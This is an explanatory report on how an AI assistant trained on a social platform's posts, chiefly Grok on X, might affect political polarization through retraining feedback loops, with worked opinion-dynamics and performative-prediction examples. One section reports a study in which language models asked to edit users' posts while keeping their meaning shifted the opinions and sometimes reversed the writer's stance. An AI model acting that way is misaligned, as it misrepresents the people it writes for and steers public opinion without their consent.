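# AI assistants trained on a social platform that post back to it: the effect on polarization

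## The loop between a platform and an assistant trained on it

Some social platforms host an AI assistant trained partly on their users' posts. The assistant posts on the platform, people read and reply to its posts, and what they write can be used to train its next version. The clearest case is Grok, a family of large language models that answers questions in public on X, formerly Twitter. This loop might push political camps further apart, bring them closer together, or have no detectable effect.

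In 2025 a user on X asked Grok which of three Nigerian politicians it would vote for, judging only by competence, capacity and credibility. Grok replied publicly that Peter Obi's cleaner record gave him "a narrow edge". Another user wrote, "You are an enemy to this nation. We should treat you as one." Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) reproduce the exchange in *@GROKSET*, from their collection of about 1.1 million posts in threads involving Grok. They find that people often ask Grok to settle political arguments. X's terms allow the company to train later models on such a thread, including Grok's answer, unless the users have opted out.

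The loop has four steps: posts shape the assistant, the assistant writes, readers' opinions respond, and readers write the next posts. The Nigerian thread shows only Grok's answer and the angry reply. It doesn't show which posts, if any, led Grok to prefer Obi, or whether any reader's opinion of him changed. The person who wrote the reply may have held the same view for years.

Effects multiply around the loop, so a link that passes nothing on stops it. In an invented example, posts on an issue shift by 10 points on a 100-point scale. The assistant's views shift by half as much, or 5 points, and its public replies carry the full 5 points to readers. Readers move by a tenth of that, or half a point, and four fifths of their change shows in what they post next, so the original 10-point shift returns as 0.4 points. As long as no link magnifies what it receives, the loop can be no stronger than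 its weakest link, which here is the readers' response. That limit no longer holds if the assistant magnifies what it receives, which it could do by giving each camp a more extreme version of what that camp already writes.

### How posts reach the assistant

Platform text gets into an assistant's answers through pretraining, through fine-tuning and through live search.

In pretraining, a developer trains a model to predict the next word in a very large body of text by adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. A single post hardly changes the weights, but an assumption that recurs in millions of posts changes them considerably, and the effect lasts until the developer trains again. The *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), published by Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, shows the resulting delay. SpaceXAI collected the listed data no later than June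 2026, and the model reached the European market in mid-July. A June post could therefore affect answers some weeks later at the earliest. A post from August had to wait for another round of training, although SpaceXAI also states that it refines the model "continuously" on newer data, without giving a schedule. New generations come more slowly. The *S-1/A*, the 2026 prospectus of its parent company, SpaceX, lists four major versions since November 2023.

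Fine-tuning is a further round of training on a smaller and more selective set of examples, some of which come from users. X says on its help page for Grok that it may use people's conversations with the assistant for this purpose, and that a thumbs up or thumbs down can bring a conversation into the training data even when the user has opted out. Unlike posts, ratings show what people wanted to read. If people in a quarrel reward answers that favor their own side, a model tuned on their ratings can learn to side with whoever is asking, even if its developer removed every partisan post from the pretraining text. If people on both sides rate the same answer, their ratings could instead favor wording that neither side objects to.

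Live search lets Grok use new text without any training or change to its weights. When asked a question, Grok can search public X posts and the web, and the software adds the text it finds to the question as input. In an exchange collected by Migliarini and colleagues, a user pressed Grok about X's restrictions on opposition accounts in Turkey. Grok answered with details of account blockings from that same year, which it had most likely found by searching.

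Posts on X can affect Grok's answers within minutes through search, but take months to do so through retraining. If someone disputes an answer, Grok can retrieve the objection while answering the next person. The effect of search fades quickly, because newer posts crowd out older ones and the model itself retains nothing. Retraining affects every later conversation, including those outside X and those in which Grok doesn't search. These differences make an experiment on one route weak evidence about the other.

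Grok's own output takes these routes too. X lists the "results" of conversations with Grok among its training material. Grok's replies in threads are public posts, and the help page mentions no filter that would keep them out of a search. SpaceXAI also reports that it trained Grok 4.5 partly on synthetic data (text that AI models generate for training), some of it produced by an earlier model, Grok 4.3. This report calls the share of training data written by earlier versions of the assistant the own-output share, or *s*. It matters because heavy training on model output can make a model lose its rarer content, an effect researchers call model collapse.

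The help page also says that X may share a person's profile, posts and interests with Grok's developer to personalize the answers, either by default or by choice, depending on the setting. This bears on polarization because two camps that get different answers may lose a text they would otherwise have in common.

### What the companies have disclosed

The company behind Grok appears under different names in the documents, though the assistant is still called Grok. The company began in 2023 as xAI and became SpaceXAI after SpaceX acquired it, together with X, in February 2026. On October 4, Musk said that the name would change again, to SpaceXSI (Chu, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, 2026). SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated October 12, use the new brand but still list SpaceXAI LLC as the legal entity.

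In July 2024, X stated on its support page that Grok "has not been pre-trained on X data", according to the technology news site Thurrott. The same page allowed X to use public posts for training and fine-tuning from then on. ABC News' *One Tech Tip* reported that X had turned this permission on for everyone without much notice, and that people who objected had to find the setting and turn it off. Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026) reported that American users still had to opt out in June 2026.

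X committed in 2024 to stop using EU data to train Grok (Law Society of Ireland, *AI training comes under DPC scrutiny*, 2025). In March 2025, Switzerland's data protection commissioner closed a preliminary investigation into X's use of posts to train Grok, noting that users can object to the use of their public posts (FDPIC, *Conclusion of preliminary investigation X formerly Twitter*, 2025). Three weeks later, the Irish Data Protection Commission (2025) opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully processed the personal data in European users' public posts. In its announcement, the Commission took it as given that Grok's training data included such posts.

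The most direct evidence comes from disclosures under the EU's AI Act, which obliges providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content (Maynard, *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*). The first version of xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), dated July 8, lists "social media posts" among the pretraining data without naming a platform. Five weeks later the company issued a second version, in which SpaceXAI lists "X social media posts", adds images and clips from X, and gives X as an example of the sites that may account for the largest share of the material it crawled. So X posts are in the pretraining data of the current line of models. The 2024 statement does not contradict this, because it concerned an earlier Grok and the practice has since changed.

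X defines public data as posts, profiles, public audio rooms, and "metadata" such as engagement and reposts. A developer could use this metadata to give popular posts more weight than ignored ones, and the assistant would then learn from what the platform rewards rather than from everything its users write. Whether the company does this is not public.

The company has also not disclosed what fraction of the training text comes from X, how it filters the posts, how much of the material Grok itself wrote, or how much influence user ratings have. The EU form requires only a broad size band, and Grok 4.5 falls in the top one, above 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). SpaceX reports about 350 million "daily posts" across X and Grok. If each contained 30 tokens, which is a guess, a year of them would come to roughly 3.8 trillion tokens. That is an upper figure, since the count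 includes reposts and interactions with Grok, and the developer may use only a small part. The published figures are therefore consistent with X posts making up either a large or a very small share of the training text.

The company has resisted saying more. The *xAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, which grades AI developers on openness, gave it zero for disclosing how it acquires data. When California passed a law requiring high-level summaries of training data, the company sued to block it, arguing that the law exposes trade secrets and compels speech (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). It told the court that details of its datasets are "highly valuable — and kept secret", as quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. The case was before an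 appeals court by July 2026, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. The company has been more open with investors about the general idea. SpaceX calls X a "distribution and data engine" for its AI business, which fairly describes two of the four links.

Meta has a similar arrangement. It acknowledged in September 2024 that it had trained AI on public Facebook posts, according to Fortune (2024), and people can talk to its assistant, Meta AI, in Messenger, Instagram and WhatsApp. AARP, the American association for older people, advises its members that Meta offers no opt-out for posts, only a form for objections. Only the user sees Meta AI's answers in a Messenger chat, however, whereas Grok replies in public posts. Reddit announced agreements in 2024 that gave Google and OpenAI access to its users' posts, and late that year it began testing Reddit Answers, which answers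 questions by summarizing threads. This is closer to the search route than to an assistant that posts in the discussion.

### What polarization means

People use "polarization" for at least four different things, and an assistant could raise one of them while it lowers another.

The simplest measure of polarization is the spread of opinions, which is how far people's opinions are from the average, regardless of group. Statisticians usually express it as a standard deviation. Another measure is the opinion gap, *g*, the distance between the average opinions of two political camps. Suppose five people hold opinions on some policy between 0 (firmly against) and 1 (firmly for). Three belong to camp A and two to camp B.

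| Situation | Camp A | Camp B | Average of all five | Gap *g* | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Everyone moves up by 0.1 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.7, 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Each camp scatters | 0.0, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the average | 0.25, 0.30, 0.35 | 0.50, 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

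When everyone moves up by 0.1, public opinion changes but the camps remain as far apart as before. An assistant with a political slant could have this effect on its readers. Evidence that an assistant leans one way or persuades people is therefore not enough to show that it polarizes them. A researcher also has to know whether the two camps moved by different amounts. The last row shows the reverse case, where the average stays the same and the gap halves. When the camps scatter, the spread grows but the gap does not, and one member of camp B ends up close to a member of camp A.

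Affective polarization is dislike of the other political side. Survey researchers often measure it with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The researchers then take the difference between each person's ratings of their own party and the other party. This dislike can be strong even when people disagree little, so two neighbors who score 0.45 and 0.55 on every policy can still detest each other's parties. The angry reply in the Nigerian thread expresses this kind of dislike, since it condemns the other side as an enemy without making any argument about a candidate's competence.

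Sorting means that people of different politics choose different sources, networks or AI models. (Political scientists also use the word for a different trend, the growing match between party and ideology.) Sorting can happen without anyone changing an opinion. If the three members of camp A left X for another platform, *g* among the five would still be 0.50, but an assistant trained on X would from then on learn only from camp B.

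All four definitions describe people, but the assistant learns from posts, and the two can differ widely because some people write far more than others. If the person at 0.1 and the person at 0.8 write ten posts each, the other three write one each, and every post expresses its writer's true opinion, the average post is at about 0.13 in camp A and 0.78 in camp B. The gap between the camps is then 0.66 in the posts a model would train on, compared with 0.50 among the people. Some posts are not written by people at all. SpaceX notes that its daily count may include posts by AI and by accounts that AI manages.

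The same difference can mislead anyone who uses posts to track polarization over time. If the person at 0.1 tires of arguing and drops to one post, the gap between the posts falls from 0.66 to 0.58, even though none of the five people has changed their opinion.

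## Opinion models in which the assistant does not learn

People on a platform influence each other whether or not an assistant takes part, so the effect of an assistant has to be measured against the effect of ordinary talk. Since the 1970s, researchers have modeled that talk by representing each person's opinion as a number, specifying whose opinions the person hears, and giving a rule for updating the number. In recent years several groups have added an AI system to these models. The AI writes and people respond, but nothing people post changes the AI.

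### How talk changes opinions

In Morris DeGroot's 1974 model, people repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions they hear, which can include their own. An average can't lie outside the numbers that went into it, so the most extreme person on either side can't move further out, and the distance between the two extremes can't grow. The gap between the camps' averages may grow for a while, for instance if the moderates in one camp all listen to its most extreme member, but it can't exceed the distance between the extremes. If everyone is connected, at least indirectly, the process ends in complete agreement, as Chitra and Musco (2019) note in *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks*.

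Political disagreement often lasts for decades, which pure averaging can't explain. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen dealt with this in 1990 by giving each person an innate opinion, the view the person would hold without any influence from others. The weight a person keeps on it is called stubbornness, or *λ*:

new opinion = *λ* × innate opinion + (1 − *λ*) × weighted average of the opinions heard

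This model can produce lasting division because people's innate opinions keep pulling them back. But since the model still works by averaging, nobody ends up outside the range of the innate opinions, and two camps that talk usually end up closer together than they would in isolation.

In bounded confidence models, people ignore opinions that are too far from their own. In the best known, the Hegselmann-Krause model of 2002, each person takes the plain average of all the opinions they hear that lie within a fixed range of their own (Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan, *Opinion Dynamics: A Comprehensive Overview*, 2025). Suppose that range is 0.35, with three people at 0.3 and three at 0.7. The two groups are 0.4 apart, so they ignore each other and the gap never changes. Now add one person at 0.5, whom both groups can hear. After one round the groups are at 0.35 and 0.65, close enough to listen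 to each other, and after the second round everyone is at 0.5. When opinions change quickly, however, intermediate opinions can disappear too soon, which leaves many people stuck in extreme clusters (*Opinion dynamics: Statistical physics and beyond*, 2025).

Some models add repulsion, meaning that people move away from those they dislike. If two camps at 0.3 and 0.7 each back away by a tenth of the distance between them at each step, the gap grows from 0.4 to 0.48, then to 0.58, and so on until the camps reach the ends of the scale. In the other three models, talk alone cannot push people beyond the range of opinions they started with.

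The choice of model therefore determines much of the predicted effect on polarization. Kumar and Yao (2026) point out in *Analysis and Consensus Control of Emergent Dynamic Polarization in Minimally-Nonlinear Opinion Dynamics* that when earlier models produce polarization, it comes from a mechanism the modeler put in, such as negative ties, stubborn people or confirmation bias.

There is little evidence about which rule people follow. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) attributes this to the cost of collecting data on human behavior. The Friedkin-Johnsen model has more support than most, including from studies of small groups, book clubs and the negotiations over the Paris climate agreement. In those settings people met to discuss a shared subject, which is quite different from scrolling through strangers' posts.

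### Two camps that talk mostly among themselves

An invented example shows how the Friedkin-Johnsen model works. Two camps of equal size have innate opinions of 0.3 and 0.7, so the innate gap, *g*\*, is 0.4. Everyone has a stubbornness of 0.5. When listening to others, they give 7/8 of their attention to their own camp and 1/8 to the other.

In the first round, members of the lower camp hear an average opinion of 7/8 × 0.3 + 1/8 × 0.7 = 0.35. Their new opinion is 0.325, halfway between that average and their innate opinion of 0.3. The upper camp moves to 0.675 in the same way, and the gap between the camps falls from 0.4 to 0.35.

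Each camp hears mostly itself, so the difference between what the two camps hear is 7/8 − 1/8, or three quarters, of the gap between them. Half the weight goes to what people hear and half to their innate opinions, which gives a rule for the gap:

next gap = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.75 × present gap = 0.2 + 0.375 × present gap

The gap goes from 0.4 to 0.35, 0.331 and 0.324, and settles at 0.32, where the rule returns the same number it started from. At that point the camps stand at 0.34 and 0.66. The ratio of the final gap to the innate gap is the peer contraction, *c*:

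*c* = 0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8

Talk has removed a fifth of the innate gap. Without stubbornness, the gap would shrink by a quarter each round and fall below 0.03 within ten rounds. If people kept their stubbornness but listened to both camps equally, *c* would be 0.5. If they ignored the other camp, *c* would be 1 and the full innate gap of 0.4 would remain.

### Changing whom people hear

A platform can shift the balance of attention between camps without posting anything itself. Chitra and Musco study this by adding a "network administrator" to the Friedkin-Johnsen model. The administrator represents a ranking algorithm that strengthens ties between users who agree and weakens ties between those who don't, while keeping each user's total interaction the same. Users settle on new opinions, the administrator adjusts the ties again, and the two steps repeat until nothing changes.

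They ran the model on two small networks: 548 Twitter users who discussed the 2013 Delhi election and 556 Reddit users who posted in its politics forum. They measured polarization as the variance of opinions, which is the square of the spread. When the administrator could change the strength of ties by up to half, it rose about 60-fold in the Twitter network and 700-fold in the Reddit network.

These multiples are so large mainly because the variance was already tiny. In this version of the model, a person's innate opinion counts only as much as one connection of ordinary strength. The average Reddit user in the data had about 32 connections. If all of them have ordinary strength, the user's stubbornness is 1/33. With 28 connections in the user's own camp and 4 in the other, the two-camp calculation gives a *c* of 1/9, so talk leaves only a ninth of the innate gap. If the platform then replaces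 the four connections across camps with connections inside the camp, the full innate gap returns. The gap is then nine times as large as before and the variance 81 times as large, but nobody has become more extreme than their innate opinion.

Chitra and Musco call the starting condition "fragile consensus". They prove that in random networks with two opposed camps, the variance depends, up to a constant factor, on the number of ties between the camps and hardly at all on the number within them. How fragile a real platform is depends on how stubborn its users are. With a stubbornness of 0.5, as in the earlier example, completely separating the camps widens the gap only from 0.32 to 0.40 and raises the variance between them by 56 percent. Chitra and Musco did not measure stubbornness, and they inferred innate opinions by running the model backward from the sentiment of users' posts.

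The administrator could even increase the disagreement it was meant to reduce. In the Reddit network, disagreement between connected users rose unless the administrator was allowed to change the ties by about 70 percent. A penalty on large changes to a few ties led the administrator to spread small changes over many, which nearly removed the problem. With the penalty, the variance rose by at most 4 percent and disagreement by at most 5 percent.

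### An AI that edits what people hear

An AI can also change what people hear without changing the network. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) first tested whether language models alter the opinions expressed in people's writing when they edit it. They used nine models from five families (Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen) and human texts on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. They asked the models either to improve an existing Twitter post or to turn a one-sentence argument into a post, while keeping the user's voice and meaning. A set of five classifiers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor) before and after the edit.

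All the models shifted opinions in a consistent direction on most topics. Google's Gemma 3 12B made Twitter posts more favorable on every topic in that set except atheism, where it moved them toward "against". Llama 3.1 8B's rewrite of one mildly feminist post raised its score from 0.70 to 0.97.

These averages exclude edits that reversed the writer's position, on the assumption that a user would be unlikely to post them. Reversals were common on some topics. Gemma 3 12B turned 61 percent of the posts against feminism into posts in favor, but only 0.4 percent of the posts in favor into posts against. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna were 19 and 0.9 percent. Some reversals seem to have happened because the model missed sarcasm. For example, one model rewrote a mocking post about melting ice, tagged as a climate hoax, as an earnest call for action. Including the reversals did not change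 the overall pattern.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also had the models write their own statements on each topic. The opinions in those statements correlated moderately with the direction of the models' edits (0.41), accounting for about a sixth of the variation (0.41² ≈ 0.17). On atheism, the models wrote favorable statements but edited posts to be less favorable. A test that only measures the opinions in a model's own statements could therefore miss much of its influence as an editor.

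The scores come from classifiers with an average accuracy of about 87 to 90 percent, and no human readers checked the scores. Adding conservative or liberal instructions to the prompt moved the measured bias in the expected direction, which supports the method.

#### The invisible neighbor

Tsirtsis and colleagues then placed such an AI between the users of a Friedkin-Johnsen network. Users no longer hear an opinion *x* directly. They hear the AI's version of it:

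*mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*

Here *ν* is the AI's neutral point, the one opinion it leaves unchanged, and *m* is the share of the original opinion that the AI keeps. With *m* = 0.9 and *ν* = 0.8, an opinion of 0.4 reaches readers as 0.44. The formula also fits an AI that explains posts, such as X's "Explain this post" feature, which the same researchers audited. In that case, the opinion that reaches readers is the one the AI's added context supports.

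With this formula in the update rule, each new opinion is a weighted average of three parts. If stubbornness is 0.3 and *m* = 0.9, 30 percent of the weight goes to the person's innate opinion, 63 percent to what other people think, and 7 percent to the AI's neutral point. The AI therefore has the same effect as an "invisible neighbor" whom everyone hears and who never changes their mind.

Seven percent sounds small, but the effect builds up. Readers absorb part of the bias and write posts that contain it, and the AI then edits those posts too. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the final shift in average opinion with the AI's one-off bias, the average change from a single edit of everyone's innate opinion. They assume that all users are equally stubborn and that each person receives as much attention as they give. The first round then passes on a fraction 1 − *λ* of the one-off bias, and each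 later round adds *m*(1 − *λ*) times what the round before it added. The sum is

(1 − *λ*) / (*λ* + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *m*))

With *λ* = 0.3 and *m* = 0.9, this comes to 0.7 / 0.37, or 1.89. If the average innate opinion is 0.5 and the neutral point is 0.8, a single edit shifts the average by 0.03, and the network eventually increases that shift to 0.057. The average can approach the AI's neutral point but never pass it.

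Amplification occurs only when *m*(1 − *λ*) is larger than *λ*, which makes the factor exceed 1. With a stubbornness of 0.5, that can't happen for any *m* below 1, so the people in the two-camp example would end up with less than the one-off bias.

#### The simulation on Twitter

The researchers next simulated the process on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower connections. They replaced the straight-line formula with curves fitted to Gemma 3 12B's edits. In the main comparison, 60 percent of users had the AI edit everything they posted. The average opinion always moved in the direction of the AI's bias, and moved further when users were less stubborn. For abortion, the shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. It was largest when the two sides were almost equal in number and the AI favored the smaller one.

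The figure of 8.9 is a maximum over many settings. In the straight-line model, even if everyone used the AI, a factor that large would require a stubbornness of about 0.1 or less, meaning that people give about 90 percent or more of the weight to what they hear. Tsirtsis and colleagues used real connections between users, but they assigned the innate opinions at random and did not observe anyone changing their mind.

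### The average and the gap

Tsirtsis and colleagues start their simulated users in two groups, with opinions around 0.25 and 0.75, but report only the shift in the average opinion, not the change in the gap between the groups. Their set-up is also poorly suited to studying the gap, because they scatter the two groups at random over the network, so users are no more likely to be connected to people who agree with them than to people who don't. Both groups therefore see much the same mix of opinions, and editing that mix can do little to change the distance between them.

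The two-camp example, in which people mostly hear their own side, is more informative. If the AI edits everything people hear, the gap in what reaches them is *m* times what it would otherwise be. The neutral point drops out, because it pulls both camps by the same amount. The final gap, as a share of the innate gap, is

0.5 / (1 − 0.375*m*)

With *m* = 0.8 this is 0.71, compared with 0.80 without an AI. An AI that slightly weakens every stance therefore brings the camps closer together, even if it has a strong political slant.

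Tsirtsis and colleagues assume that *m* is below 1. This report extends the formula to an AI that sharpens stances, which would have an *m* above 1. With *m* = 1.2 the result is 0.91, so the AI undoes more than half of the convergence that talk between the camps had produced. Above *m* = 1.33 the camps would end up further apart than their innate opinions, which ordinary averaging can't cause.

| Situation | Camp A | Camp B | Average | Gap |
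|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innate opinions | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0.50 | 0.400 |
| Talk without AI | 0.340 | 0.660 | 0.50 | 0.320 |
| AI softens stances (*m* = 0.8), neutral point 0.5 | 0.357 | 0.643 | 0.50 | 0.286 |
| AI softens stances (*m* = 0.8), neutral point 0.8 | 0.407 | 0.693 | 0.55 | 0.286 |
| AI sharpens stances (*m* = 1.2), neutral point 0.5 | 0.318 | 0.682 | 0.50 | 0.364 |

The editing experiment does not settle which kind of AI is more realistic. Tsirtsis and colleagues picked some examples to illustrate strengthening, including the feminist post that went from 0.70 to 0.97 and several posts about religion that became sharper at the other end of the scale. The reversals have the opposite effect, since they move one side's posts to the other side. The fitted curves aren't straight lines, so no single value of *m* describes them, and the same model could soften one camp's posts while sharpening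 the other's.

### Assistants that people can ignore

In the models so far, the AI influences everyone. People may well disregard an assistant whose answers seem too far from their own views, and bounded confidence models allow for that. *Quantifying the Impact of Large Language Models on Collective Opinion Dynamics* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2026) adds an AI to one such model, the Hegselmann-Krause model. The AI is a separate participant with a fixed opinion between −1 and 1. Some people never use it. Others rely on it partially, counting its opinion as one more opinion when it is close enough to their own. The rest rely on it fully and adopt its opinion.

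Li and colleagues ran 100 simulations for each of several thousand combinations of settings. When nobody used the AI, the final spread of opinions averaged 0.267. It was 38.6 percent higher, at 0.370, when everyone relied partially on the AI, and zero when everyone relied on it fully.

The zero is built into the model, since everyone copies the same fixed opinion. The rise under partial use shows that one AI with the same opinion for everybody can leave people further apart. This is probably because an AI near one end of the scale attracts the people close to it while everyone else ignores it. In the simulations, the spread was smallest when the AI's opinion was in the middle, which fits this explanation. The averages cover AI opinions from −1 to 1, so an assistant that stays near the center would have a different effect from the average.

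Li and colleagues welcome the larger spread as greater diversity of opinion. The spread doesn't measure whether two political camps moved apart, because the model has no camps, only opinions drawn at random. Stubbornness also means something different here. It ties people to their present opinion rather than an innate one, so it slows changes of opinion but doesn't pull people back after they have drifted toward the AI.

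### Assistants that adapt to the person

A real assistant may also tailor its answers to the person who asks. Grisold and Schneider (2026), in *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, simulated 50,000 group discussions of 50 controversial statements, such as one on whether parents should have the right to genetically modify their unborn children. Language models played both the people and the assistant. Over several rounds, each person rated a statement on a five-point scale, gave a short reason, and read another person's views and, in most settings, the assistant's. The assistant had instructions to agree, disagree or stay neutral. It received either no information about the person, a profile with details such as religion, or the person's latest answer.

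The researchers measured how far the average final rating differed from the average in the same discussion without an assistant. In mixed groups, a neutral assistant with no personal information changed the average by 0.069 points. A disagreeing assistant changed it by 0.123 points without personal information and by 0.211 points with the person's profile. The profile also strengthened the effect of an agreeing assistant, but agreement changed ratings less than disagreement did. Grisold and Schneider suggest that this is partly because people who already hold an extreme view cannot move further in the same direction.

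A neutral assistant had more effect in groups of similar people, where the difference was 0.123 points. Grisold and Schneider argue that like-minded people push each other toward the extremes and a neutral voice holds them back. If that happened in like-minded groups on both sides of an issue, the gap between those groups would shrink. The published measure can't confirm this because it records the size of a change but not its direction, so an assistant that calmed a group could get the same score as one that radicalized it. The simulated people are also a weak substitute for real ones, since language models tend to flatten the differences between social groups, as the researchers acknowledge.

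The two-camp example gives a rough idea of what agreement alone could do to the gap. Suppose an assistant repeats each person's current opinion back to them and takes up a fifth of the attention they would give to other people. This has the same effect as raising the share of attention people give to their own camp from 7/8 to 9/10. The gap then settles at 0.333 instead of 0.320. It is slightly wider because people give less attention to the other camp, but it is still well below the innate 0.4.

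## Opinion models in which the platform retrains on what it has influenced

Unlike the models in the previous section, the models in this section include retraining, so they cover all four links of the loop. However, they only represent each link as a formula and assume the link's strength. Most of them describe a platform that predicts people's opinions and shows them the predictions, directly or through the content it selects. An assistant fits this description if "prediction" means the view its answers convey.

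### Predictions that change what they predict

A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce "performative" predictions, which influence the outcome they predict. Its central concept is the distribution map, which assigns to each possible model the data people would produce if that model were in use. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data don't depend on which model is in use.

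Developers usually respond to changing data by retraining. In the idealized version that Perdomo and colleagues study, the developer deploys a model, collects the resulting data, trains the model with the smallest average error on that data, then deploys the new model and repeats the process. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data that results from deploying it returns the same model.

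The biased-coin example in *Performative Prediction* can also describe two political camps. Suppose that without the platform, 40 percent of camp A and 60 percent of camp B would support a policy. The platform predicts support in each camp, and its prediction shifts support from this baseline, up 0.3 points for every point the prediction is above 50 and down 0.3 for every point below. The first model predicts 40 and 60, which moves actual support to 37 percent in camp A and 63 percent in camp B. Retraining on those figures moves support to 36.1 and 63.9. With further retraining, support settles at 35.7 and 64.3, so the gap has grown from 20 points to 28.6. The predictions now match actual support exactly, so accuracy is not evidence that a platform has left opinion unchanged. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, compare stable models to echo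 chambers because the data collected while a stable model is in use never contradict it.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the model's influence is small relative to the curvature of the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes. Plotted against the model's settings, the loss has to be shaped like a bowl. In a steep bowl, new data move the lowest point only slightly, while in a shallow one the same data move it a long way. The condition is

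sensitivity of the data to the model × sensitivity of the loss's slope to the data / curvature of the loss < 1

The first factor measures how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit. The other two together limit how far the best model shifts when the data change by one unit. If the product is below 1, each retraining changes the model less than the one before. In the two-camp example it is 0.3, so each round removes 70 percent of the remaining distance to the stable model. The theorem does not directly cover a model like Grok, because it requires a convex (bowl-shaped) loss and the loss of a large neural network is not convex.

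A stable model need not be the one with the smallest error. In the example, the platform would have a smaller error if it predicted 25 and 75 percent. Actual support would then be 32.5 and 67.5 percent, so each prediction would be off by 7.5 points. But one-sided groups are easier to predict, and under squared error that advantage outweighs the 7.5-point miss. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. Here a platform that took its own influence into account would push the camps further apart than one that only retrained. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can even be the worst available, once the error includes the model's effect on the data.

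### When retraining does not settle

Some populations have no stable model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) repeats an example from the 2020 paper in which people always contradict the platform. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is above one half and 1 otherwise. A developer who retrains on the latest data gets models that alternate forever between predicting 0 and predicting 1.

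Even where a stable model exists, finding it may be impractical. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that when the product in the convergence condition rises just above 1, finding a stable model becomes as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem with no known efficient method. This is true even with squared error and data that change linearly with the model.

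Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by allowing a mixture, which means choosing at random among successive versions of the model. They prove that this mixture is stable, however people respond, if the training method's average error over time approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. In the contrary population, retraining on all the data collected so far, instead of only the latest, is enough. Starting from 0, the predictions then run 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6 and approach one half. A developer that keeps old posts in its training set is closer to this procedure than one that discards them. However, the guarantee is about the developer's error, not polarization, and a mixture can be stable with the camps close together or far apart.

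Much of what people post also depends on events that no assistant influences. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) models the data as a mix of a part that responds to the model and an outside part that drifts on its own. Outside data make it easier for retraining to converge. If they make up 60 percent of the total, the product in the convergence condition can be as high as 2.5 instead of 1. But the stable model moves whenever the outside data do, and retraining follows it with a delay. After an election, for example, the views expressed by an assistant and its users could both change without either having influenced the other.

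### What retraining converges to

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what repeated training finds when the model's own influence is strong. The answer depends on a "stable signal", *f*\*, a part of the outcome that the model does not affect. In Hardt's example, the outcome is how long people watch a video and the stable signal is the video's quality. With signal strength *a* and feedback strength *b*, the average outcome is *a f*\* + *b f*, where *f* is the current prediction. A model trained by least squares, which minimizes squared error, learns the average outcome, so

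*f*(next) = *a f*\* + *b f*

At a stable point the next prediction equals the present one. Then *f* = *a f*\* + *b f*, so (1 − *b*) *f* = *a f*\*, and

*f* = *a* / (1 − *b*) × *f*\*

Each round multiplies the distance to this point by *b*, so retraining converges if *b* is between −1 and 1.

Suppose two political camps are 3 points apart on immigration and 1 point apart on trade, and *a* is 1. The first model is badly wrong, showing no gap on immigration and a 4-point gap on trade.

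| Round | Immigration, *b* = 0.5 | Trade, *b* = 0.5 | Immigration, *b* = 0.9 | Trade, *b* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 2.1 | 12.3 | 6.5 |
| Limit | 6 | 2 | 30 | 10 |

Strong feedback enlarges the signal and slows convergence, but the final ratio between the issues is 3 to 1 in both cases. This ratio is what Hardt means by the direction of the signal. The first model's mistake disappears with retraining, so if the camps actually agreed on trade, any division it showed there would fade to nothing. In this opinion model, as long as *b* is below 1, retraining can enlarge a division that people already have, but it can't sustain one that comes only from the platform.

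The loop enlarges the division exactly when *a* + *b* is above 1, because the factor *a* / (1 − *b*) is then also above 1. In Hardt's example, clicks depend 90 percent on how prominently the platform displays an item and 10 percent on the item's quality. Here *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.9, so the factor is 1 and the model ends up with the true signal, although it takes 22 rounds to remove nine tenths of the initial error. The factor is also 1 if people's opinions are a weighted average of their own view and the platform's, because the weights add up to 1, so the loop reproduces the original division without enlarging it. The camps in the coin example moved apart because the platform's influence was added to their own views instead of partly replacing them.

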